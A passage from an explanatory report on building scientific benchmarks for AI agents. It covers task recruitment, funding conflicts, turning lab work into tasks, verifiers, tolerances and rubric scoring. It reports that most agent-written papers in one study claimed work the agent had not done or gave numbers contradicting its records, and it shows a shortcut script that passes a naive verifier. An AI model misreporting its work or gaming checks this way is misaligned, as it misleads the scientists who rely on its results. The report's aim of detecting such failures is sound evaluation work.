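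The team has since made it easier to get credit. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, the newer general version, the team promised to acknowledge anyone with at least one accepted task, because difficult tasks take much longer to make. Terminal-Bench-Science offers co-authorship for a single accepted task, according to Snorkel AI. This suits scientists who have one good workflow and don't want to invent two more. Version 3.0 also ranks both individuals and organisations by their number of accepted tasks, which gives companies a reason to submit tasks in bulk.

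Co-authorship is usually a stronger incentive for junior scientists than for senior ones. A doctoral student may be delighted to appear on a widely cited paper, even among hundreds of names, while a professor with 200 publications has much less to gain.

Few payments to task writers are documented. Prizes like the $5,000 for a top question in Humanity's Last Exam encourage people to look for questions that are hard for models, and obscure facts are an easy source of them. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) advertises co-authorship and awards from a pool of more than $100,000 for contributions to the benchmark of that name. Divided evenly among the 960 outside submissions, $100,000 comes to about $104 each, although the organisers reserve the awards for high-impact contributions.

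That is far less than the experts' time would normally cost. An earlier call for agent tasks, *Bounty diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*, asked for problems that would take a professional earning about $200,000 a year at least six hours. At roughly $100 an hour, doing such a task once costs at least $600, not counting the time needed to write instructions and a marking scheme. At $600 each, 960 tasks would cost $576,000. Most outside contributors to Agents' Last Exam must therefore have had reasons other than money.

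LifeSciBench's writers, by contrast, were paid but not named in the paper. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the writers were paid, or whether it was by the hour or by the task. The difference matters because hourly pay rewards slow work, while pay per accepted task rewards whatever gets through review fastest. The vendor, Tacit, asked for the names to be left out, so the writers get no public credit and outsiders can't look up their expertise.

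The organisers of open calls also appeal to scientists' wish to influence AI companies. In its invitation to contribute to Terminal-Bench-Science, Snorkel AI promises scientists that a task about their own field will push the companies to improve there. The promise is credible because developers cited Terminal-Bench-Science and Agents' Last Exam, among other outside benchmarks, when they launched models in September 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* page. The Berkeley team also gives AI companies full records of how their agents worked on its tasks, so that the companies can see where the agents went wrong.

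A scientist who is tired of cleaning spectra by hand has a good reason to write a careful task about it, since a faulty task could teach future agents the wrong method. The same motive could lead someone to write a task that only their laboratory's preferred method can pass. A reviewer from a rival group would probably notice this, but one from another field might not.

### Who is missing

Terminal-Bench-Science expects contributors to build their own tasks, including the container and the verifier. The team offers help, but a bench biologist who has never used GitHub is unlikely to apply. LifeSciBench asked its writers for a prompt, any supporting files and a rubric, none of which requires programming. Agents' Last Exam gives the programming to engineers, who may misunderstand what the scientist meant.

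Senior scientists seem more likely to advise or review than to write. In its call, Terminal-Bench-Science asks specifically for heads of laboratories and senior researchers as reviewers. The project also names nine scientific advisers, including the cosmologist Jo Dunkley and the biologist Aviv Regev, but Terminal-Bench doesn't describe what they do. This division of labour has some merit, because junior researchers usually run the analyses and know where the data goes wrong. But their supervisors may be better at judging whether a result matters, and the tasks could lack that judgement.

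Open calls may also draw on a fairly small group of people. Dillmann and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, one of the nine advisers to Terminal-Bench-Science, are both listed as contributors to Agents' Last Exam. Two names are not much evidence, but if the same people write tasks for several benchmarks, good scores on all of them are less independent than they look.

Recruitment is also geographically uneven. The 118 affiliations in Agents' Last Exam include no university in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and most are in the United States. In Xpertbench, by contrast, about 61% of the experts come from China's leading universities and specialist institutions. LifeSciBench doesn't list its writers' countries. Terminal-Bench-Science covers more ground, with 22 countries, but its weekly meetings are on Monday mornings in California, which is the middle of the night in East Asia.

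Location matters more for work that depends on local conditions than for solving an equation. An agent that can plan a clinical trial for an American regulator may be of little use in Brazil. Crops, diseases and laboratory budgets also vary from place to place, and a task writer at a wealthy university might never think to test what an agent would do without an expensive instrument.

Some fields are missing because of the recruitment rules. Terminal-Bench-Science asked for tasks from the natural sciences and mathematics, and later engineering, so economists and psychologists have little reason to apply. LifeSciBench's industry requirement excludes most ecologists, although OpenAI presents it as a life sciences benchmark.

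### Who pays

Terminal-Bench argues that science benchmarks must reflect the priorities of scientists "rather than outside interests". Snorkel AI's page about Terminal-Bench-Science says, "Scientists, not model developers or vendors, set the bar". Snorkel AI is itself a vendor of expert-made data, and it supports the project with a grant. The model developers Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai gave the project free use of AI systems for its leaderboard. The Laude Institute, which hosts the project with Stanford, and several smaller donors also supported it.

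This help is valuable because running the tests is expensive. Testing the nine models in the first release cost about $41,000, including about $27,000 for Anthropic's three. Few academic groups could afford to repeat this every time a new model appears.

Snorkel AI announced its grants programme in February 2026 with a commitment of $3 million (Snorkel AI, 2026) and increased it to $30 million in October. Under Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions*, recipients get access to the company's experts, engineers and partners rather than cash, and the value of a grant is the company's own estimate of what these services are worth. Recipients own what they make but must release it under an open licence. They must also acknowledge Snorkel's support and include its researchers as co-authors where normal academic rules justify it.

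Sponsors could influence a benchmark without changing any of its tasks. A company that supplies experts can affect which fields have enough of them, and a project that relies on free access to models may be reluctant to upset the companies that provide it. Snorkel AI also has a commercial interest in being known as the firm behind respected tests, because developers who want to do well on those tests are potential customers. According to a copy of an advertisement on a job board, Snorkel AI sought someone to run the grants programme's "go-to-market motion", a business term for selling a product.

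Personal connections add to the concern. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the two lead advisers to Terminal-Bench-Science, is a professor at Stanford, and Snorkel AI's page about the benchmark also lists Anthropic as his affiliation. He and Chris Ré, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, both sit on the steering committee of the grants programme that supports the project. There is no evidence that either of them did anything improper, and people with this much expertise often have several roles. But Snorkel AI doesn't explain who chose Terminal-Bench-Science for a grant, or whether committee members step aside when their own projects are considered.

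The best reply is that Terminal-Bench-Science's proposals and reviews are public, and anyone with enough money can rerun the tasks. If a task unfairly favoured one company's models, that company's rivals would have good reason to point it out. The results are also mildly reassuring, since OpenAI isn't among the listed donors, yet its GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Snorkel AI's version of the leaderboard, ahead of every model from the companies that gave credits.

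Open review is much better at catching flaws in individual tasks than problems with the choice of what to test. Reviewers can object to a bad task on protein imaging, but they never see an ocean science task that nobody had the time or support to write. Public lists of funders help only a little with the second problem. Listing the tasks that each sponsor's staff or experts worked on would be more useful.

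LifeSciBench has a more direct conflict of interest, because OpenAI built the test and its own life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, ranked first on it. Liu and colleagues disclose this and ask readers to keep it in mind. Scientists who hadn't written the tasks validated them, but Tacit coordinated both the writers and the validators. Outsiders have fewer ways to check the result than with Terminal-Bench-Science because, according to the paper, licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what OpenAI can release.

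Public money could make benchmarks less dependent on companies, and governments don't usually have their own models on the leaderboard. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition, now closed, offered British organisations a share of up to £4.5 million for this kind of work. Governments do have their own priorities, and the UK wanted the datasets to help the AI industry grow.

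## Turning research work into a task an agent can attempt

Most task writers start with work they have already finished, because they know how it turned out and roughly how long it took. But a finished project needs a lot of reworking to become a test. Its folder contains the answer, and the scientist probably never wrote down some of the knowledge behind it. Reviewers approved 464 proposals for Terminal-Bench-Science and scientists then submitted 386 tasks, but only 70 were in the first release. According to Terminal-Bench, few tasks are scientifically interesting, hard for agents and precise enough to grade all at once.

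### From a laboratory decision to a task

The DNA library task in Gamow's LabBench is based on trials in which the laboratory's scientists used different amounts of the cutting enzyme Tn5 for different times and measured the resulting fragments. They chose the preparation that used 5 microlitres of Tn5 for 2 minutes over alternatives such as 2.5 microlitres for 5 minutes.

Reilly and colleagues begin by searching a laboratory's archive for decisions like this one, where both the evidence and the choice are on record. Many real decisions are unsuitable. For example, a laboratory may prefer a shorter reaction because the sequencing machine is free only that afternoon, which no agent could infer from the measurements. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, the laboratory software company Benchling describes learning to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning when it makes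 tasks. The Tn5 decision is suitable because the measurements alone support it.

The author then chooses when the agent takes over. In this case, the agent starts when the laboratory has measured the fragments but not yet chosen a preparation. Starting earlier would be a different test, because the agent would have to decide which amounts and times to try, and starting later would leave it little to decide.

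In the second step, which Gamow calls assembling, the author gathers the records that existed at that moment and leaves out the laboratory's interpretation and decision. The author also has to remove less obvious clues. A later protocol that mentions 5 microlitres would give the answer away, and a file called "final_library" might too. In its drug-response task, Gamow also withheld the names of the four compounds, because a model might otherwise recall how a compound kills cells without looking at the data. The disadvantage is that the agent knows less than the scientists did, who could look up the compounds.

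The instruction also has to state what the agent must hand in. In LabBench the agent must commit to a next step, so a balanced survey of every preparation is not an acceptable answer. The format should be easy to get right. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, which draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) criticizes "clerical difficulty", such as when an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. Gamow writes the rubric at this point, as its third step.

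The task author packages the data and software in a container and leaves the answer out. Bercovich warns that an agent can usually read any file added while the container was being built, so a forgotten answer file can ruin a task. Harbor copies in the test files only after the agent has finished. The author should also open the container and use it, because a missing library or an unreadable file is easy to overlook on a computer where everything already works.

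Authors then solve the task themselves. Bercovich wants this reference solution to investigate the problem as an agent would have to. For the Tn5 task, a good solution would read every measurement and compare how much DNA remained in large fragments before naming a preparation. A script that only printed "5 microlitres, 2 minutes" would also pass the grader, but it wouldn't show that anyone could reach that answer from the files. If authors can't write the investigative version, they are probably relying on something they know and the agent doesn't.

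Task authors already know the answer, so it helps to have someone else attempt the task. In *Quality Assurance*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, asks for a tester who is skilled in the field, knows nothing about the task beyond its prompt, and has the same resources as the agent. For very long tasks, METR accepts a shorter check in which the tester reads the instruction, explores the container, notes anything missing and describes an approach. METR no longer takes new tasks from outsiders, but the shorter check is still a quick way to find a missing file or an undefined term.

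Gamow's last two steps are hardening, in which it reworks tasks that a solver passes trivially, and review, in which biologists verify every task. Hardening is risky because an author can make a task harder by removing a clue that the original scientists had, rather than by asking for a subtler judgement. Reilly and colleagues report that 182 of the 406 criteria in the finished benchmark were not met by any of the five agents. Their experiment with one-sentence hints showed that agents were capable of making five of the central decisions. It didn't cover most of the other criteria, so some may still depend on information that the agents never received.

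### Unpublished work and published papers

Gamow used laboratory data that models are unlikely to have seen online. The main attraction of unpublished work is that an agent can't have memorized the answer. The author can also explain why the laboratory did what it did, and may still have records of the failed attempts. But no outside reviewer has checked the result, and if the data stays private, nobody outside the project can check the task either.

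In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the agent reads how a group of laboratory experiments were set up and ranks them by the outcome it expects. The public tasks come from journal articles, and the private ones come from experiments that the benchmark's makers ran with partner laboratories. For the public tasks, the rules forbid agents to look up the results or reconstruct them from memory. Testers can check the agent's log for lookups, but the rule against using memory is almost impossible to enforce, because a correct prediction looks the same whether the model reasoned its way to it or partly remembered the published results.

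A more direct check is the closed-book probe, in which testers ask the model for the answer without letting it do the work. If the model answers correctly, they have reason to suspect that the task tests memory. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses this probe in its 52 tasks, which come from real laboratory records.

Some unpublished work has no answer yet. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an idea for following up one of their own papers and listed conditions that any acceptable follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A paper could meet every condition and still be mediocre, but the conditions give graders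 something definite to look for when there is no published result to compare against.

Published papers are much easier to collect, and many come with their data. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in ten fields, each based on a paper. The agent receives the raw data and related literature but not the paper itself, although its model may already have been trained on that paper.

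The company Edison Scientific built *BixBench3*, released in August 2026, from 20 published studies in computational biology. For each task, the agent receives a research objective, a general plan of analysis and 7 to 241 gigabytes of raw data (Koch, 2026). It must produce 4 to 14 result files, such as a table of the genes that are more active in one tissue than another. A program compares these files with the published versions.

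Many of the 138 result files depend on earlier ones. The agent can make 56 directly from the raw data, while 44 need a second stage of analysis and 38 need three or more stages. This is a sensible way to convert a whole paper into a task, because an agent that makes a mistake late still gets credit for its earlier work, and a reader can see where it went wrong.

Of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.48, meaning it reproduced about half of the files. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. With only 20 tasks, those differences mean little. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525.

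Across all models, files made directly from the raw data scored 0.30 on average, and those that needed three or more stages scored 0.24. This drop is surprisingly small, because if each of three stages succeeded independently 30% of the time, only about 3% of attempts would get all three right (0.3³ = 0.027). Runs therefore seem to go well or badly as a whole. Koch found a similar pattern in the logs, where the weakest runs were about twice as likely as the average run to stop too early or get stuck repeating a failed step.

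A benchmark built from papers also inherits their mistakes. If a published table is wrong, the benchmark fails agents that do the analysis correctly and passes those that repeat the error. An author working from unpublished data can make mistakes too, but can at least be asked about them.

OpenAI avoids the problem by generating the data. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that the company controls how the data is generated, so it knows the right answer and a program can check it. However, generated data can only reproduce the laboratory problems its makers thought to simulate, and real instruments fail in other ways too.

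### Recorded measurements in place of an instrument

Giving an agent a folder of data doesn't test whether it would have taken the right measurements. Letting it operate real instruments would, but they are slow, expensive and easy to damage, and nobody can reset one to the same state for hundreds of trials. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruments with recordings. Their benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and their electrical and magnetic behaviour.

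An experimentalist contributes a prompt, a marking scheme, the raw measurements and a description of each data column. Software turns the measurements into a virtual instrument that the agent controls with the same kind of commands as a real one. When the agent sets a magnetic field that the experimentalist used, it gets the recorded reading. The software interpolates between recorded settings. For example, if the resistance was 100 ohms at 1.0 tesla and 110 ohms at 1.2 tesla, linear interpolation gives 105 ohms at 1.1 tesla.

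In one task, the agent has to find the temperature at which a thin superconductor goes through a particular transition. At each of several temperatures, it increases the current I, reads the voltage V and fits the curve V ∝ Iᵅ to the readings. The transition is at the temperature where α equals 3. The agent chooses the temperatures and currents, so it has to notice if its readings leave a gap around the transition.

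Depending on the model and harness, agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements with the instruments but only 28–46% of those for analysing them. When Cai and colleagues gave the agents recorded data instead of the instrument, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79% on analysis, and GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 44% to 81%. These models were several versions old when the study came out in November 2026, so newer ones may do better at both measurement and analysis.

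The agents may have done better because they no longer had to run the measurements, or because they received cleaner data than they might have collected themselves. Either way, the same physics became much easier when the agents took over after the measurement instead of before it, so a good score on clean data that someone else collected is weak evidence that an agent can run an experiment.

The team also built 47 tasks largely automatically from published papers, and an expert checked them at the end. Agents scored higher on these tasks, averaging 3.07 out of 4, than on the tasks that experts had supervised throughout, where they averaged 1.88. Cai and colleagues suspect that the automatic tasks need narrower analysis and fewer judgements. Some of the models may also have been trained on the papers.

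A recording leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Q-DevBench's instruments don't drift, and they return the same reading whether the field is rising or falling, so they couldn't reproduce the two-branched loop in *SciWorkBench*'s magnetometer task. Measurements also take no time, so an agent gains nothing by choosing only the most informative ones. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) addresses this by giving agents a limited budget for experiments, whose results come from published measurements.

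Interpolation also fails when the agent proposes an experiment that nobody recorded. In *TwinLab-Bench*, a second agent simulates the laboratory. It reads the original records, uses calculators built from them and reports a result for whatever experiment the tested agent designs. Its results match the records far more closely than those of a language model that sees only the task description. That is a weak baseline, though, and for a truly new experiment there may be no record to check the result against.

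### Unwritten knowledge

The hardest part of writing a task is deciding how much to explain. Every laboratory has conventions that its members no longer notice, such as which samples to exclude, which units to use or what counts as a "significant" change. Correct work may fail if the instructions omit such a convention, but spelling out every step leaves the agent nothing to decide.

Take the astronomer who wants the width of a spectral line. One common definition is the full width at half maximum, the distance between the two points where the line has fallen to half its height. Another is the standard deviation of the fitted bell curve, σ. The first is about 2.355 times the second. The spectrometer itself also makes every line look wider, and some astronomers would correct for this while others would report the line as observed. For bell-shaped lines, the correction is

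true width² = observed width² − instrument width².

If the observed full width is 0.25 nanometres and the instrument contributes 0.15, the corrected width is 0.20. Expressed as standard deviations, the two widths are about 0.106 and 0.085. An agent could therefore report any of four numbers after doing the measurement perfectly, and a verifier that expects 0.20 would reject three of them. This invented example shows how the astronomer might rewrite the instruction:

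| Version | Instruction (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Before | Measure the width of the emission line near 656.3 nm in these files and give its uncertainty. |
| After | Measure the full width at half maximum of the emission line near 656.3 nm, corrected for broadening by the spectrometer. Write the width and its one-standard-deviation uncertainty, in nanometres, to width.csv. |

The new version defines the quantity but still doesn't mention the saturated readings, the drifting background or the calibration file from another session. An agent can discover all of these in the files, and the astronomer wants to test whether it does. If the instruction also said to "discard readings above 60,000 counts and subtract a straight-line background", the task would test little more than whether the agent can carry out those steps.

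A convention belongs in the instruction if a competent outsider couldn't find it in the files and another reasonable choice would change the result by more than the grading tolerance. Sometimes it is better to add the missing information to the files. For example, if the astronomer's group always rejects readings above a certain level, the author can include the detector's manual and let the agent look the level up.

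Bercovich favours short instructions that describe the end result, because he thinks an experienced engineer will understand what the author means and every extra word can introduce ambiguity. He says he holds this view more strongly than most Terminal-Bench reviewers. Short instructions suit software better than science, because engineers can usually agree on whether a web server is running, while astronomers may mean different things by "width".

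BixBench3, by contrast, specifies the methods. Koch reasonably explains that an agent could otherwise use a valid alternative, produce a table that differs from the published one, and receive a low score. The benchmark therefore tests an agent's ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. Leaving the choice of method to the agent, as *SciWorkBench* does, tests more judgement, but the graders then have to recognise good work that differs from the reference.

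Gamow's one-sentence hints show that a small change in wording can have a large effect. Reilly and colleagues had left these hints out of the original instructions because they expect an agent to work out for itself which evidence matters. An author who adds a helpful sentence during testing should therefore ask whether it supplies a missing fact or part of the reasoning expected of the agent.

A human colleague who didn't know which width to report would ask. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI systems for businesses, allows this by giving the agent a simulated business user to question. It also grades whether the agent found out everything it needed. The same arrangement would suit many scientific tasks, but it adds another source of error, because a simulated scientist might give a wrong answer or give away the solution.

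### Internet access, time limits and confidential data

Scientists look things up all the time, so a task without internet access is somewhat artificial. But an agent with access may find the paper the task came from. Internet access is much safer when the task uses unpublished material. For published work, an author can block the internet and put the necessary manuals, databases and software in the container. METR's *Specification* suggests listing the local and external resources before building anything, and human testers should work under the same rule as the agent.

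Researchers can usually tell from the agents' logs whether they allowed too much or too little access. If successful agents opened the source paper and failed ones didn't, the agents had too much. Access was too limited if several agents gave up because they couldn't download a standard reference genome, and their failures don't show that they can't do the science.

Time limits are mainly meant to control cost, but they can easily distort results. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on LabBench, where Opus took a median of 35 minutes per task. A 20-minute limit would have stopped Opus on at least half of the tasks and made it look much worse at biology than Astra. To set a sensible limit, an author needs to know how long the work takes. METR asked human testers to keep a log and to stop the clock while a long program ran. An agent's limit has to include that waiting time.

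Bercovich wrote a task that required installing Windows XP, which alone took 30 to 60 minutes. He allowed agents two hours, but the task was too slow to run routinely and never made it into the official set. Terminal-Bench also tried telling agents how many minutes they had left, but dropped the idea because the agents started to behave irrationally towards the end. A time limit is too short if many agents are still making progress when it expires. A memory limit that the instruction doesn't mention can cause similar problems, because an agent may choose a good method that the container can't run.

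Authors who use confidential data may overlook that when an agent opens a file, its contents normally go to the company that runs the model. Permission to share the data with colleagues therefore isn't enough. The author may also have to let the data be published. Q-DevBench includes private measurements from physics laboratories, and Cai and colleagues plan to release the raw files for every task. Physicists may be happy to release their data once their own paper is out, but a drug company probably won't be.

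Patient data needs stricter treatment, including consent or another legal basis for using it in a benchmark. Removing names is often not enough, because a rare disease, a birth date and a postcode can together identify someone, and a genome can do so alone. Hospital scans may also include the patient's name in the file's metadata. An author who discovers such a problem after release can't reliably withdraw the data.

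Anonymising the data can also spoil the task. Suppose an agent has to estimate how long patients survive after an operation. If the author shifts every date by a different random amount, the intervals become meaningless and the task has no right answer. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount preserves the intervals but not the seasons, which would matter in a study of influenza. Authors therefore need to rerun the reference solution on the anonymised files. If the result has changed, they can try a method that alters the data less, or generate artificial records with the same structure. If neither works, the hospital may have to run both the test and the model on its own computers.

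## Grading the agent's work

A short program can grade the astronomer's spectral-line task by opening width.csv, reading the number and comparing it with 0.20 nanometres. No program of that kind can tell whether an agent had good reasons for putting one experiment before another, so a task that asks for those reasons needs a rubric.

Verifiers suit tasks that produce a testable output, such as those in Terminal-Bench-Science. A verifier costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result for the same files, regardless of how confidently the agent writes. But it tests only what its author thought to test.

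Rubrics suit tasks where the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion, such as reviewing a study or recommending a treatment. Liu and colleagues chose them for LifeSciBench because a response can reach the right broad conclusion but omit an essential caveat. However, someone has to judge whether a response meets each criterion, and two markers may disagree.

The choice of grader depends more on the output than on the field. In one LifeSciBench task, the model plans how to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a vector, a DNA molecule that carries genes into cells. Most of the points are for exact sequences of DNA letters, which a program could check as well as a person could. It could also simulate the assembly to test whether the pieces join.

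### A verifier for Raman spectra

In Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines on a material and a little of the light comes back with its wavelength shifted. The spectrum shows how much light returns at each shift. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Its spectrum has a "G" peak near 1,580 cm⁻¹, which comes from the carbon lattice, and a "D" peak near 1,350 cm⁻¹, which appears where the lattice has defects. The ratio of the D peak's height to the G peak's therefore indicates how damaged the sheet is.

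Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, uses such spectra to show how to build a test for agents. The guide comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It takes an existing public task and rebuilds it in eight steps, using eight synthetic spectra. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and report the defect ratio. A common curve for a Raman peak is

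I(x) = h / (1 + ((x − x₀)/w)²),

where x₀ is the peak's position, h its height and w half its width at half height.

The obvious verifier would compare the agent's ratio with the known one. To test that idea, the team wrote a script that did no fitting and simply divided the height of one peak by the height of the other. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, the script got the expected ratio on all eight spectra, so a verifier that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks.

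The shortcut is much less reliable on real data. Suppose the D peak is 40 units high and the G peak 100, a ratio of 0.40. If stray light adds 20 units to each peak, a script that reads raw heights gets 60/120, or 0.50. A proper fit would include the background and still find 0.40. An agent that had learned the shortcut could pass the whole test and then misjudge a laboratory's samples.

The team responded by checking the fitted values for each peak as well as the ratio. These include the peak's width, which can't be found by reading its highest point. Other task writers can do the same by asking for an intermediate result that is hard to get without doing the work. The drawback is that the instruction then has to say which curve to fit, because another reasonable curve may give a different width.

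The guide also shows how little one can learn from a pass rate alone. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each of eight spectra three times and passed 11 of the 24 trials, or 46%. In 11 of its 13 failures it left no output file, and in the other two its fit was wrong. It was therefore correct in 11 of the 13 trials where it handed in a file, or 85%. The 46% matters to a scientist who wants to leave the agent running overnight, but the 85% is better evidence of whether the model can fit Raman peaks, although 13 trials are few and may have been the easier ones.

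The team discovered the difference by reading the logs. A verifier could report it directly if it returned separate codes for a missing file, an unreadable file and a wrong value. Someone who saw the missing-file code would then know to check whether the model stopped on its own or the harness cut it off.

### Tolerances and other valid methods

Two careful scientists rarely get exactly the same number from the same data, so a verifier needs a tolerance. The tolerance should be wider than the spread of results among competent analyses and narrower than the error caused by the mistake the task is meant to catch.

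Suppose the astronomer asks three colleagues to measure the line's width, and they report 0.195, 0.201 and 0.206 nanometres. A tolerance of 0.01 nanometres around the reference value of 0.20 would accept all three. It would reject 0.25, the answer an agent would get if it didn't correct for the broadening the spectrometer adds.

With a better spectrometer that contributes only 0.05 nanometres, the same line would look about 0.206 nanometres wide before correction. Forgetting the correction would then change the answer by just 0.006 nanometres, and the same tolerance would accept the wrong answer. A tighter tolerance might reject some of the colleagues' answers. The astronomer would do better to ask for the instrument's contribution as a separate output, or to use data from the worse spectrometer.

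Some methods give a slightly different answer on every run because they start from random numbers. An author can run the reference solution many times and base the tolerance on the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, a tolerance of two standard deviations rejects about 5% of correct answers. If the agent has to pass five independent checks of this kind, about 21% of correct attempts will fail at least one. A tolerance of three standard deviations reduces that to a little over 1%.

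Rubrics also need tolerances for numeric answers. In LifeSciBench's cervical tumour task, one criterion accepts an odds ratio from 11 to 13 and another a specificity from 12% to 16%. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, passed only 14.8% of the benchmark's numeric tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter marking may explain some of the gap in performance between exact answers and other formats. How much depends on how well the writers chose their ranges, which a reader could check only by repeating the analyses with other reasonable settings.

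A tolerance doesn't help when another method gives a very different but equally good output. The verifier should then test a property of the output rather than its resemblance to the reference solution. For example, many DNA sequences encode the same protein, so a program can translate the agent's sequence and compare the resulting protein with the reference. A proof checker is even more general, since it accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem.

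The opposite approach is to build the task so that only one method works. Liu and colleagues say that GeneBench, an earlier OpenAI test in genomics, does this by using synthetic data and experiments that remove parts of the analysis, leaving a single path to the right number. Such tasks can still be hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning level, passed only 28.7% of the tasks in GeneBench's successor, GeneBench-Pro. This approach makes grading simpler, but real data often supports more than one defensible analysis, and an agent gets no credit here for choosing among them.

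In practice, verifiers sometimes reject good work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The tasks involved websites, office systems and desktop software. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done what the task required but the verifier rejected it. One of these agents had correctly listed five book recommendations. In another seven cases (4.7%), the task was impossible, for example because a search engine no longer worked.

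The error rate varied a lot with the type of checker. WebArena, which compares answers and the state of web pages, wrongly failed five of 23 attempts. WorkArena, which looks up specific records in a business database, wrongly failed none of 24. None of these tasks were scientific, so the figures may not carry over to science. But if 10.7% of the failures on Terminal-Bench-Science were also valid work, the best agent's score at release would have been about 37.5% instead of 30.0%.

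Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't find undeserved passes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found such passes in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which counted empty responses as successes. Across the benchmarks the paper covers, faults in the tasks or grading could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% might appear as 40%.

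An author can catch an error like τ-bench's in a minute by running the verifier on an empty folder. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends control submissions, whose correct verdict is known in advance. The Raman script is a particularly good control because it is wrong in a way that a capable agent might try. Controls should also include correct solutions that use other methods, because incorrect submissions show only whether the verifier is too lenient.

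### How a rubric becomes a score

Under LifeSciBench's guidelines, each criterion a task writer sets should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a marker should be able to judge it from the response alone. The writer also decides how many points each criterion carries. Reviewers check that the question calls for everything the rubric gives points for.

One task shows how much those decisions matter. The model has to review a study that compared liver samples from 80 people with an inflammatory liver disease and 40 healthy people. The study used GrimAge, a formula that estimates biological age from chemical marks on DNA. The patients' average estimate was higher, and the study concluded that their livers were ageing faster. The rubric covers three groups of mistakes:

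| Mistakes in the study | Points |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the age estimates | 18 |
| Cleaning the data and correcting for differences between batches | 24 |
| Combining duplicate measurements | 26 |
| Total | 68 |

A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points, or 47.6 here. Finding every mistake in the last two groups earns 50 points, so a response can pass even if it accepts the study's main conclusion without comment, while finding every mistake in only the first two groups earns 42 points, which is too few to pass. The rubric gives 12 points for saying that the analyst must check a particular column of technical information, but only 4 for pointing out that researchers developed and tested the formula on blood, not liver.

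The writer may have chosen these weights because they help separate strong responses from ordinary ones. The technical check is easy to miss, while many models would probably notice the problem with blood and liver. But the weights are a poor guide to how much harm each mistake would do in a real study, and a scientist who uses the score to choose an assistant probably cares more about that harm.

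LifeSciBench turns the points into two results. The normalised score divides the points earned by the points available on each task, then averages over all tasks. The task pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model reaches 70%. These were the results at release:

| Model | Normalised score | Task pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
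| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind earned more than half the points but passed just over a third of the tasks because much of its work was partly right. On 109 of the 750 tasks, it averaged at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that in such cases models may miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete.

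GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the measure. Its normalised score is 11% higher, but its pass rate is 40% higher. A modest improvement can push many responses over the pass mark if they were just below it, so a company that wants to advertise progress will usually prefer the pass rate.

Results for different kinds of work are more useful to a scientist than either overall figure. GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of translation tasks, which connect laboratory findings to patients, but only 30.3% of analysis tasks. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links. It scored 71.1% on scientific communication, but that category has only nine tasks. These figures date from June 2026. OpenAI has since released a successor, described in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), so they understate what its best life-science model can do now.

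FrontierScience, which OpenAI published in December 2025, uses a simpler design for its research track. Scientists with doctorates wrote 60 research problems, each with a 10-point rubric, and a response needs at least 7 points to pass. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, passed 25%. Results are easier to compare across problems because every rubric has the same total. LifeSciBench totals vary, so a 5-point criterion may be a large part of one rubric and a small part of another.

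Both benchmarks set the pass mark at 70%, but there is no obvious reason why that number should be right for every task. A better way to choose a pass mark would be to ask scientists which of a range of responses they would use, then check what scores those responses had received.

### When partial credit changes the ranking

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking can decide which agent comes first. Suppose two agents attempt the same four tasks and earn these shares of the available points:

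| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Fully correct | At least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 100% | 80% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 25% | 75% |

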